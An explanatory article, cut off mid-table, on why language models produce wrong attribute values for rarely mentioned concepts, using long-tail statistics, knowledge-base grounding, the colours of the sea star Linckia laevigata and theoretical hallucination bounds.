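# Why language models invent attribute values for rare specialist concepts, and how knowledge bases can correct them

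## What are attribute values, long-tail concepts and knowledge bases?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write one word at a time. People increasingly use these models to look things up, and much of what they look up is the value of a property of some thing, such as the colour of a beetle, the signs of an inherited disease or the birthplace of an actor. Models usually answer correctly about famous things but often give wrong answers about obscure ones. The wrong answers read just as well as the correct ones, and people who need to ask rarely know enough to notice the error.

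One remedy is to compare the answer with a structured record that people have compiled from sources. Whether this helps depends on what the record contains and what was wrong with the answer.

### Concepts, attributes and values

Computer scientists write a simple fact as a triple of concept, attribute and value. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such facts about famous and little-known entities, calls the three parts subject, relation and object. It gives an example about the actor Jet Li: (Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing). Here "place of birth" is the attribute and "Beijing" is the attribute value. A specialist triple from microbiology has the same form: (*Escherichia coli*, cell shape, rod).

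"Concept" here covers both individuals, such as Jet Li, and kinds, such as a species or a disease. A person has one birthplace, but members of the same species may look different, and a disease has several signs, so an answer can be right about three of them and wrong about a fourth.

### How a model produces a value

During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. When someone later asks for the cell shape of *E. coli*, the program uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It doesn't look up a stored record on *E. coli*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025)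 points out that the model must always guess the next word during training, even when the text so far doesn't settle what it should be.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, derived from synthetic facts, that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 250 megabytes of facts. The paper also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public knowledge base, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the facts. The number of passes is perhaps the more important figure, since ordinary training text may mention an obscure fact only once or twice.

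A model may also be unable to recall a fact that is encoded in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually got it right when prompted with the passage in which it originally appeared, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without an extra reasoning step. Facts from Wikipedia are especially likely to be encoded because developers tend to favour it as training text, but a more obscure fact, such as the leg colour of a rare beetle, may not be encoded at all.

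A hallucination here means a plausible but false statement by a model. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4, a leading model of that year. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The 1996 novel is by Stuart Woods.

### The long tail

Writers mention a few things very often and most things rarely. Under Zipf's law, the usual approximation, the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. Plotted in descending order, the counts form a narrow, high head and a very long, low tail.

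English Wikipedia gives a usable picture. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia alone and marked where its text mentions each entity. Part of their data is a count of the hyperlinks that lead to each one:

| Links to the entity | Number of entities | Share of all linked entities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
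| 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

So about three quarters of the linked entities have ten links or fewer, while the 13,000 at the top must take more than a tenth of all 115 million links, and probably a much larger share. (Links undercount mentions, since Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article.)

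The tail persists in larger collections of text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the full training text of an open model, 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for names drawn at random from Wikidata, and found the same shape for people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The pattern holds even for a short list of familiar names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in another open training corpus and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appeared far more often than nearly all the others.

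Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers often use a substitute for counting a concept's mentions, such as the number of views of its Wikipedia page. Across the 2,000 entities that Mozafari and colleagues compared, page views and mentions had an average rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean identical order, 0 no relation). Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, it was 0.10. Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation tends to weaken within a narrow range, and it also fell to 0.41 among the 200 most-mentioned. But 0.10 is low enough to make page views a poor guide to which of two obscure concepts appears more often in a model's training text.

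Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of the long tail in their survey of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Sun and colleagues rank entities by popularity and divide them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. When they measured popularity by votes on the film site IMDb, the first group had 767 titles, the second had 4,113, and the tail had more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. Draetta and colleagues instead use the number of facts Wikidata records about an entity. Here, a long-tail concept means one of the very many concepts that each appear rarely in the text a model learned from.

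Specialist fields also have long tails. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes most biomedical vocabularies as having a few common terms and a majority of rare ones. Bacteria are a more extreme case. Paul Jensen of the University of Michigan counted the articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, that name any of more than 43,000 known bacterial species in the title or abstract. Ten species account for half of the articles, *E. coli* alone for 21%, and nearly 74% of the species have none, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *What is a Model Organism?* (2025). Even those species have probably been written about somewhere, since a formally named species normally has a published description, but a model's training data cannot contain much about them.

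### Knowledge bases and grounding

A knowledge base is a structured store of concepts, their attributes and the values of those attributes. Wikidata is the largest general-purpose knowledge base that anyone can edit. It dates from 2012 and by early 2025 held about 1.65 billion statements, most of which have the triple form described above. Each concept has an identifier that does not depend on its name. The Buffalo Bills, an American football team, are Q221626 and the city of Buffalo is Q40435, although a newspaper may call either one "Buffalo". Entity linking is the task of matching a name in a text to the right identifier.

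Curated scientific databases are narrower, and specialists control their contents. The Human Phenotype Ontology is a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease, and its annotations link diseases, most of them rare and inherited, to terms in the vocabulary. An annotation gives the disease, the sign and the source of the claim. Many also give a frequency, which can be one of several bands, from "obligate" (every patient has the sign) to "very rare" (1–4% of patients). An annotation can also record that a disease does *not* produce a sign.

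Grounding means taking a value from an external record of this kind, or checking a value against one. It is useful partly because the record may be right where the model is wrong, and partly because people can inspect the record. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that once a fact is in a model's weights, it is separated from its source and the conditions under which it holds, so nobody can cite it, audit it or cleanly withdraw it. In a knowledge base, a curator who finds a mistake in an annotation can look up the paper behind it and correct one line.

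But knowledge bases have long tails too. In the Wikidata categories that Draetta and colleagues examined, a few entities have a great many recorded facts and most have few. Sun and colleagues found that popularity and number of facts often rise together. A concept that rarely appears in a model's training data is therefore also likely to have few recorded facts, even though a check would be most useful for such concepts.

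### Four ways to disagree with the record

If a model gives a value that the knowledge base does not confirm, there are four possible explanations, so the value is not necessarily a hallucination.

It may be false, like the wrong author for *Choke*.

An attribute value that is missing from a knowledge base may still be true. For example, a model may correctly name the birthplace of a little-known cartoonist whose Wikidata entry doesn't list one. Someone with access to a biography could check the answer. A missing value should therefore be treated as unknown rather than false, which is called an open-world reading.

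An attribute value may be true of only some members of a species, as when a model answers "orange" for a sea star that comes in several colours. Similarly, a displaced lens in the eye is a recognised sign of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, but many people with the syndrome never have one. Whether such a value is an error depends on the claim. It is correct to say that the sea star can be orange but wrong to say that it is orange, and a database field with room for one word can't record that difference.

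A model may also supply a value that nobody can check. GTDB's *Release 226 statistics* (2025) lists 136,646 bacterial species clusters, which the database forms by comparing genomes. That is three times the number of species in Jensen's count, and up from 107,235 one release earlier. Most bacteria are hard to grow in a laboratory, and researchers have never grown many of them. A model will readily give a preferred growth temperature for a species that nobody has grown. The value might be right, but there is no measurement to compare it with, so we have no basis for calling it true or false.

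A program that compares answers with a knowledge base can find only a match, a conflict or a blank. True but unrecorded values and uncheckable ones both produce blanks, and a value that holds for some members of a species can produce a conflict, as a false value does. Published error rates therefore depend on how researchers score these cases. Sun and colleagues count every answer as a hallucination unless it matches the record or the model declines to answer. Their questions all start from a recorded fact, which limits scoring errors, but an answer that names a co-author whom the record omits would still count as a hallucination. Calderon and colleagues count an answer as incorrect only if it contradicts the known fact. They group unverifiable answers with refusals and leave them out of the score, along with correct answers that are more or less specific than the reference.

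In their experiment, these exclusions make up less than 5% of responses, as one would expect when every question comes from a Wikipedia article and has a single agreed answer. It would be a mistake to assume the same figure for uncultured bacteria.

### Where wrong values do harm

Ecologists and microbiologists keep trait databases, which are tables with a row for each species and a column for each property, such as body size, diet or growth temperature. Many of the cells are empty, and a language model can fill thousands of them in an afternoon. Unless the curator labels the new entries, users can't tell a wrong one from a measured value, and the error enters every analysis of that column. The damage is worse when the model has made a group-level guess, inferring the value from what is typical of the genus or family. These errors make related species look more alike than they are, rather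 than cancelling out, and biologists often use the table to study the differences between related species. Even well-studied bacteria differ from *E. coli* in basic metabolism, as the American Society for Microbiology points out, so *E. coli* is a risky template for other bacteria.

Wrong attribute values can also cause errors in image recognition, though this is less obvious. Some classifiers compare a photograph with a written description of each candidate class, and developers can have a language model write the descriptions. If two wading birds differ mainly in leg colour, one wrong colour word can make the classifier mistake the first bird for the second. The classifier outputs only a species name, so nobody sees the faulty description unless they go back and read it.

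Developers also use models to generate training data for other models, sometimes because real text about rare concepts is scarce. Badhe and colleagues describe this as artificially flattening the long tail. An invented value can then appear in many generated sentences, while the true value appears in one paper or none, so the next model has more opportunity to learn the invented value than the true one. Badhe and colleagues also discuss model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models degrade, losing rare content first and replacing it with generic approximations.

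## Was the orange sea star a hallucination?

*Linckia laevigata* is a sea star that lives on tropical reefs across the Indian and Pacific Oceans and is famous for its bright blue colour. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) use it in *ARMADA* to illustrate hallucination. They write that a language model asked for all the possible colours of the species may include "orange" and "yellow", which they call incorrect and implausible. They argue that a program should therefore take such values from a knowledge base.

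But in parts of the animal's range, most individuals are orange, so "orange" is a correct answer. "Yellow" probably is too, although there is less evidence for it. The paper's knowledge base didn't list either colour.

### What Jin and colleagues report

ARMADA is a method of making extra training data for models that handle both pictures and text. It starts from a photograph with a caption, changes a visible property in the caption, and uses an image-editing model to change the photograph to match. In the worked example, the caption describes a blue *L. laevigata* on a coral reef. The program links the species name to an entry in a knowledge base and picks a new colour from the values listed there, blue and dark blue. It uses a language model only for properties missing from the knowledge base, such as the background, where "coral reef" might become "sandy bottom".

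Jin and colleagues built this knowledge base themselves. They took the species and their parent categories from Wikidata, then had a language model extract each species' visual attributes and their possible values from its Wikipedia article. They used GPT-4 for every step that needed a language model, so GPT-4 also compiled the list that made "orange" look wrong, but it did so with the Wikipedia article as a source.

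The paper contains no transcript of a model answering "orange" or "yellow", and no figure for how often one does. The authors checked 73 replacement values from GPT-4 and found one inappropriate. But their method looks up the colour of a linked species in the knowledge base, so those 73 values probably described backgrounds and similar details. Their classification experiment, the only one on named species, used photographs of mammals. The sea star is an illustration, and none of their measurements seems to depend on it.

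### What colour is the animal?

The best evidence on the orange colour predates the paper by 26 years. Williams and Benzie (1998), in *Evidence of a biogeographic break between populations of a high dispersal starfish*, compared the enzymes and mitochondrial DNA of *L. laevigata* populations in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. An orange form predominates in the populations they sampled from Thailand and South Africa, and a blue form in the 23 populations from the West Pacific. The colour regions matched the genetic ones, even where these did not follow the boundary between the oceans. Animals from reefs several hundred kilometres off north-western Australia, in the Indian Ocean, had the colours of Pacific animals and were genetically similar to them.

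"Predominates" allows for exceptions, and there are many. Otwoma and Kochzius (2016), in *Genetic Population Structure of the Coral Reef Sea Star Linckia laevigata*, collected 138 blue animals at nine sites in Kenya, Tanzania and Madagascar. Kochzius, Seidel and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic population structures of the blue starfish Linckia laevigata*, had three blue specimens from the Andaman Sea, which borders Thailand. An animal's location therefore makes some colours more likely but doesn't establish which colour it is.

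Colour also varies with depth. According to the Western Australian Museum's *Blue seastar*, the species is usually bright blue and sometimes greenish blue, but animals from deep water may be completely orange. Blue animals are more common in shallow water, where they get more sun, and biologists quoted in the University of Otago's *Funding boost to find out how colour protects sea stars from heat* hypothesise that the blue pigment may help them tolerate heat and ultraviolet light. According to the Natural History Museum's *Have you seen this starfish*, the museum asked divers for photographs to find out whether genes control the colour and whether colour is related to habitat. It needed photographs of living animals because specimens lose their colour once out of the sea.

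Two specialist sources record yellow animals. The Natural History Museum lists yellow among the colour forms, along with orange, pink, grey, purple, green-blue and light blue, and the University of Otago lists yellow, grey and purple. The two aren't fully independent, since the Otago project builds on work at the museum by Suzanne Williams, who also co-wrote the 1998 study. Yellow also shades into orange, so two divers could easily describe the same animal differently. Neither source gives a location or a count for yellow animals, so they don't show how common those animals are.

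Biologists also disagree about where the species ends. Williams (2000), in *Species boundaries in the starfish genus Linckia*, found that *L. laevigata* and its spotted relative *L. multifora* look like a single species genetically, although people can tell live animals apart. Williams also found that *L. laevigata* probably contains two regional groups. If taxonomists made those groups separate species, only one would keep the name, and "orange" could become a much less accurate answer for it. *The genome of the charismatic sea star Linckia laevigata* (2025) provides a genome sequence that should help biologists study such questions.

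### Why the list had no orange

Either the Wikipedia article did not mention orange when Jin and colleagues processed it, or GPT-4 missed the word. The paper doesn't reproduce the article or give the date of the copy used, so readers can't tell from it which happened.

Their quality check would not have caught the omission in either case. They examined 113 extracted attributes and found four incorrect, an error rate of 3.5%. This rate measures how many extracted values are wrong, not how many true values are missing. An entry with "blue" and "dark blue" passes because both are true.

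Reading about this animal naturally leads to an incomplete list of its colours. Its English name is the blue sea star, and Kochzius and colleagues deliberately sampled only blue individuals in both of their genetic studies, because colour tracks genetic differences and mixing the forms would have confused the comparison. That was sound biology, but it means that the hundreds of specimens they added to the literature were all blue. A reader who tallied colours from these papers would conclude that the species is always blue.

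The gap could also cause problems inside ARMADA. Besides swapping one listed colour for another, the program can swap the species for a similar one. In the worked example, it recolours the photograph of the blue *L. laevigata* to orange and changes the caption to name *Henricia leviuscula*, a different sea star. (An earlier passage of the paper describes the edit as turning *L. laevigata* itself orange.) If the image editor changes only the colour, the result is a good picture of an orange *L. laevigata* labelled as another species. A classifier trained on many such pairs might learn to misidentify the form common in Thailand.

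### Three ways to check "orange"

Suppose a model answers "orange" and the knowledge base entry lists only blue and dark blue. A program that rejects any unlisted value, as Jin and colleagues in effect recommend for this attribute, would discard a true one. This matters little for ARMADA, which needs only a few safe colours to make training pictures. It matters more to someone who has photographed an orange sea star off Thailand and wants to know whether it could be *L. laevigata*, because the program would wrongly rule that out.

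The program could instead mark "orange" as unresolved. ARMADA's pictures would come out the same, since a cautious program wouldn't paint with unresolved colours either, but orange would not be recorded as false, and a curator could come back to it. However, "tartan" would get the same mark, so a curator with thousands of unresolved values wouldn't know which to look up first and might look up none.

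A third policy is to consult another source, but the result depends on which one the program opens. The Cook Islands Biodiversity & Natural Heritage database lists vivid blue as the species' key feature and records that a visitor found five or six pure white ones near a harbour in 1998, but it doesn't list orange. Taiwan's National Museum of Natural Science lists blue, orange, grey and green.

| Source | Colours it gives | Orange listed? | Yellow listed? |
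| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARMADA's knowledge base | blue, dark blue | no | no |
| Cook Islands Biodiversity & Natural Heritage | vivid blue, a few white | no | no |
| Western Australian Museum | bright blue, greenish blue, orange | yes | no |
| Kochzius and colleagues | blue, orange, green, violet | yes | no |
| National Museum of Natural Science | blue, orange, grey, green | yes | no |
| University of Otago | royal blue, yellow, grey, purple, "other forms" | no | yes |
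| Natural History Museum | blue, light blue, green-blue, yellow, orange, pink, grey, purple | yes | yes |

A program that stopped after the Cook Islands database would have two sources without orange and might wrongly reject it with more confidence than before. Each list gives the colours its compiler thought worth mentioning, often for one part of the ocean, and even the longest leaves out white. A colour's absence from a list is therefore only weak evidence against it. The program should accept "orange" once a reliable source lists it, and otherwise keep looking or leave it unresolved.

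Rejection needs something stronger, namely a statement that rules the value out. Such statements exist. The Natural History Museum describes each surface of *L. laevigata* as one uniform colour, and uses multicoloured spots to tell *L. multifora* apart. If a model had answered "multicoloured spots", the program would have found a real conflict. (Even this depends on treating the two as separate species, which Williams's genetic results call into question.)

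Several pages can also agree because they rely on the same fieldwork, so counting sources can overstate the evidence. Yuen (2011), in *Linckia laevigata (Linnaeus, 1758)*, a student fact sheet, lists apricot, pink, grey and purple as colours outside the Great Barrier Reef, citing a study by Williams and Benzie. Kochzius and colleagues cite the same study to explain why they sampled only blue animals.

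A simple word search can also miss the evidence. The species description in Plazi's *Linckia laevigata (Linnaeus 1758)*, which comes from a survey in Hong Kong, notes that the colour varies across the species' range but doesn't name the other colours. A search for "orange" would find nothing in that passage, although a person reading it would see that blue is not the only possibility.

Whichever policy the program uses, it would do better with an entry that listed several colours, each with a source and a region or depth. The entry would record that blue predominates in the West Pacific, that orange predominates in the populations sampled from Thailand and South Africa, and that orange occurs in some deep water off Australia. The program could then also correct model output that described the species simply as orange.

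### Did the model know?

A model can give a true answer that it hadn't learned, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it had. GPT-4 may have learned about orange *L. laevigata* from text such as the abstract of the 1998 study. It may equally have guessed from sea stars in general, since orange is an ordinary colour for them. "Yellow" could have come from a close relative. The Solitary Islands Underwater Research Group's *Linckia guildingi* lists that species' colours as browns, pinks, olive green or yellow, and a model that confused the two species would produce a correct colour by accident.

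The question was also easy to get right by luck. The sources above record eight of the eleven basic English colour words for this species: blue, green, yellow, orange, pink, purple, grey and (from that one harbour) white. A program that picked two of the eleven words at random would have about an even chance of naming two recorded colours.

For the same reason, one answer that turned out to be correct doesn't suggest that the values people call hallucinations are usually true. Jin and colleagues chose this example to make a point, and the species happened to be unusually varied in colour. If the sea star came in only one colour, listing likely colours in the same way would have produced real errors, and their advice to consult a knowledge base would have looked better.

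Better questions could show whether "orange" was a lucky guess. A tester could ask the model where the orange form predominates, because "Thailand and South Africa" is much harder to guess than a colour. The tester could also ask for the colours of several sea stars that are never orange. If the model answered "orange" for those too, its answer for *L. laevigata* was probably a guess.

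## Why does rarity in the training text make values unreliable?

Language models recall facts less reliably when their training text rarely states them. Whether GPT-4 knew about orange *L. laevigata* or guessed therefore depends largely on how often its training text described one. Researchers have measured this effect in several ways, and a theorem relates a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. The theorem suits birthdays better than colours, because related species often share a colour, while a person's birthday can't be inferred from a relative's.

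### How a rare fact gets lost

Badhe and colleagues explain that training adjusts the weights in favour of a fact, on average, in proportion to how often the fact appears in the text. If the text describes a beetle's legs once, the weights shift slightly towards that description, and many later adjustments for other text can shift them back.

Rare facts are also more exposed to interference. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and common ones disturb rare ones more than the reverse. Specialist names make this worse because the software that splits text into tokens before training usually keeps a common English word whole but breaks a name such as *Linckia laevigata* into fragments that also appear in other names.

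It is often easier for a model to predict the text from what is typical of a group than from the facts about one member. Badhe and colleagues give the example of an obscure person born in 18th-century France, whom a model might just describe as a peasant. Similarly, a model can give a beetle the usual leg colour of its family. Even if the weights encode the true value, the program may not print it, because many programs discard the least probable next tokens before choosing one.

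### Recall rises with frequency

In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in the training text that were relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

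Famous facts might just be easier to guess, so Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves must have accounted for much of the model's accuracy on them. For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues turned Wikidata triples into questions. They used an entity's popularity as a proxy for how often the web discusses it, and found that models were unreliable on less popular entities.

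Models have grown a great deal since then, and size helps. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Scores fall from one level to the next partly because the author sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them, but that doesn't affect comparisons between models on the whole test.

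Better training methods, by contrast, have hardly helped. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, they rose by about 2 points per month, so a small new model may reason as well as a large old one, but it knows fewer obscure facts.

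Even the strongest models in the test answered only 22–28% of questions correctly at the most obscure level, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. An extra reasoning step helped most at the middle levels and didn't help at the most obscure one. Reasoning can help a model recall facts encoded in its weights, as Calderon and colleagues found, but it can't supply facts that are missing from them.

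Fame doesn't help equally with every attribute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared questions that ask for the name of a bridge, museum or similar entity with questions that ask when it opened or was founded:

| Wikipedia language editions covering the entity | Questions | Average share of models that gave the right name | Average share that gave the right year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
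| 6 to 15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

The last row is based on few questions, so the fall in the final column may be noise, but the gap between names and years clearly widens. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but only a few give the year it opened. Biologists often list a beetle among their specimens without describing its legs. Reliability therefore depends on how often the text states the value, and a count of the concept's mentions can greatly overstate that.

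### Does a model say more false things about rare concepts?

Recall (how much a model can supply) and precision (how much of what it supplies is right) can move in opposite directions.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as triples. A second model then judged whether passages from Wikipedia and other web pages supported each triple (precision) and how many facts from those sources the list covered (recall). In one experiment they took 200 subjects from each of three popularity groups, using the number of Wikidata statements as the measure of popularity:

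| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 | 34% | 69% | 35% | 37% |
| 20 to 49 | 34% | 64% | 37% | 43% |
| 50 or more | 47% | 62% | 47% | 48% |

Both models recalled more about popular subjects. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, was also more precise about them, while GPT-5.4 was less precise.

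These results don't establish that GPT-5.4 is more truthful about obscure subjects. Under the prompt's instructions, a very popular subject might call for 50 to 100 facts or more, a less popular one for only 5 or 10, and an unknown one for none. GPT-5.4 could therefore stop after its few highest-confidence facts about an obscure subject. Each precision figure is also based on 500 triples, so the fall in GPT-5.4's precision is only a little more than twice the sampling error.

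An unsupported triple may still be true. In the main experiment, which used a different judge, the passages contradicted only 5% of GPT-5.4's triples and neither supported nor contradicted another 28%. People have written more about popular subjects than a collection of about 20 web pages can hold, so true but unsupported triples are probably more common for those subjects. The least popular group isn't very obscure either, because Giordano and Razniewski excluded subjects with short Wikipedia articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements.

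A second experiment from the same year found the opposite for a similar model. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two small models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Depending on the type of subject, Wikipedia supported 74–88% of GPT-5's statements about the most viewed subjects and 50–63% of those about the least viewed. For the small models, the supported share fell by about half in most cases.

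Part of this gap arises because a short Wikipedia article can't support every true statement about an obscure river. When Braslavski and colleagues added search results as evidence, the gap for GPT-5 shrank by almost half, but mostly because the scores for popular subjects fell. More evidence shouldn't make true statements look less well supported, so the automatic checker evidently makes mistakes too.

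Their comparison of river lengths avoids this problem because it sets one number from the model against one number in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for the most viewed rivers, 67 km for the middle group and 99 km for the least viewed, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter. Wikidata also has errors, such as giving the Chicago River a length of 1.6 miles where Wikipedia had 156.

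The amount the models had to write helps reconcile the two experiments. GPT-5 produced about 27 checkable statements about an obscure river and 30 about a famous one, so unlike GPT-5.4, it couldn't keep to what it knew best. Asking for the leg colour of a particular beetle is closer to GPT-5's case, since the question allows only one kind of answer and the model may never have read that answer.

### Counting facts seen once

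A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones tomorrow. Statisticians use this idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, to estimate what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sightings so far are of species seen exactly once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about a fifth.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that a model that predicts text well must give some probability to statements it has never seen, about as much as such statements would have in further text. If the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the training text shows which unseen statements are true. If false statements also far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability falls on false ones. The model's error rate is then at least about equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

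The argument requires calibration. In this setting, that means that statements to which the model gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document holds at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Their simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

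error rate ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once and *n* is the number of training documents.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Their bound, again with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

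*N* is now the number of question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. *δ* measures miscalibration by comparing the model's probabilities with those in the real text, for answers the model rates as fairly likely. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the others. It also assumes that each question comes up as often in the test as in training.

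Neither bound makes hallucination inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly. The bounds apply to a model that has only been trained to predict text. Further training can reduce errors but make the model less well calibrated, although common tests still reward guessing.

### A worked example with 10,000 colours

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements about the colours of species, each using one of the eleven basic colour words. A few hundred familiar species account for 8,000 of them. The other 2,000 statements cover 2,000 different species, one statement each.

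So *N* is 10,000, *s* is 0.2 and *E* is 10, because every question has ten wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. But putting the numbers for colours into the full formula gives:

0.20 − 0.20 − 0.90 − *δ* = −0.90 − *δ*

An error rate can't be negative, so a lower bound below zero is uninformative. The bound would still be negative if all 10,000 statements were about different species, since 1 − 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.10.

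With 100 million statements, the 0.90 would fall to about 0.015, but the 0.20 would stay the same because there are only eleven colours to choose from. The 2023 bound is even less useful here. With one true colour for every ten false ones, its third term is 30, while an error rate can be at most 1. Birthdays suit the 2025 bound much better because each has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million birthday statements, a fifth of them about people mentioned once, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 18%.

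Relaxing the assumptions can weaken the guarantee further. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the 2023 bound that assumes less about unseen facts no longer guarantees anything once the training text grows past a certain size.

One can still estimate the error rate for the 10,000 colours directly. About 20% of further questions would be about species that the text never mentions. If colours were arbitrary, a model that guessed would get ten elevenths of those wrong, an overall error rate of about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this figure, to within a sampling term that is still large at 10,000 statements. So 18% is a reasonable estimate for the example, but not a guaranteed one.

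The calculation uses the 2,000 species to estimate how many other species the text never mentions, and the errors come from those others. The model may have memorised the colours of all 2,000. The 18% is an average over questions that mostly concern familiar species, but a user who asked only about unmentioned species would get a wrong colour 91% of the time.

The theorem leaves many real errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if the training text states it several times. Yet BLOOM-176B missed three quarters of the questions for which it had about ten relevant documents. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, at least for colours. Choosing one of eleven colours takes at most 3.5 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, all 10,000 colour values would fit in about 17,000 parameters. Even if linking each value to a name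 took several times as many, they would be a tiny fraction of a modern model's parameters. Weak and crowded training signals seem a likelier cause.

Miao and Kearns tested the relation on trained models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They considered treating the 2023 bound as an equation and fitting its coefficients, but the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data. They therefore rely only on the general pattern linking facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination, and anyone applying the theorem to species traits should probably do the same.

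### Colours are not arbitrary

Kalai and Vempala use what people ate for lunch, and where and when they ate it, as an example of arbitrary facts. They note that if many people had predictable eating habits, the paper's assumptions would fail and a model might hallucinate less because it could learn those habits.

If nearly every species in a genus of beetles has black legs, a model can guess the leg colour of a species it has never read about. Suppose, in the example above, that the most common colour in the genus is correct for 70% of the unmentioned species. A model that had learned that colour would be wrong on 30% of them instead of 91%, and its overall error rate would be about 6% instead of 18%. The 70% is invented, and the true figure must vary a great deal between genera. Such guesses would be wrong much more often for *Linckia*, which has blue, orange, brown and spotted animals.

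Rarity is therefore less damaging than the theorem suggests, because a model can draw on text about a species' relatives even when nobody has described the species itself in detail. But the remaining errors all involve species that differ from their relatives.

Founding years are closer to the arbitrary facts described by the theorem, since any recent year is plausible. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Capitals are also better documented, which must explain some of the difference. The test excluded questions that a model could answer by inference, so its scores for obscure concepts probably understate how accurately models give colours, shapes and other traits that related concepts tend to share.

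### What writers leave out

Training text can be distorted as well as incomplete, because people tend to leave out what everyone knows and mention what is unusual. Linguists call this reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on language models. They had crowd workers rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of the eleven basic colours. They then sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with two to four (such as apples) and 115 that come in any colour (such as shirts).

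Writers did leave out obvious colours. In the digitised books, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of the single-colour objects, compared with 20.3% for the any-colour ones. Paik and colleagues also asked models to complete sentences such as "Most apples are ...", and the models' answers were closer to the distorted colour patterns in the text than to people's judgements.

Those models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger ones. The table gives results for the single-colour objects:

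| Method | Most typical colour correct |
| --- | --- |
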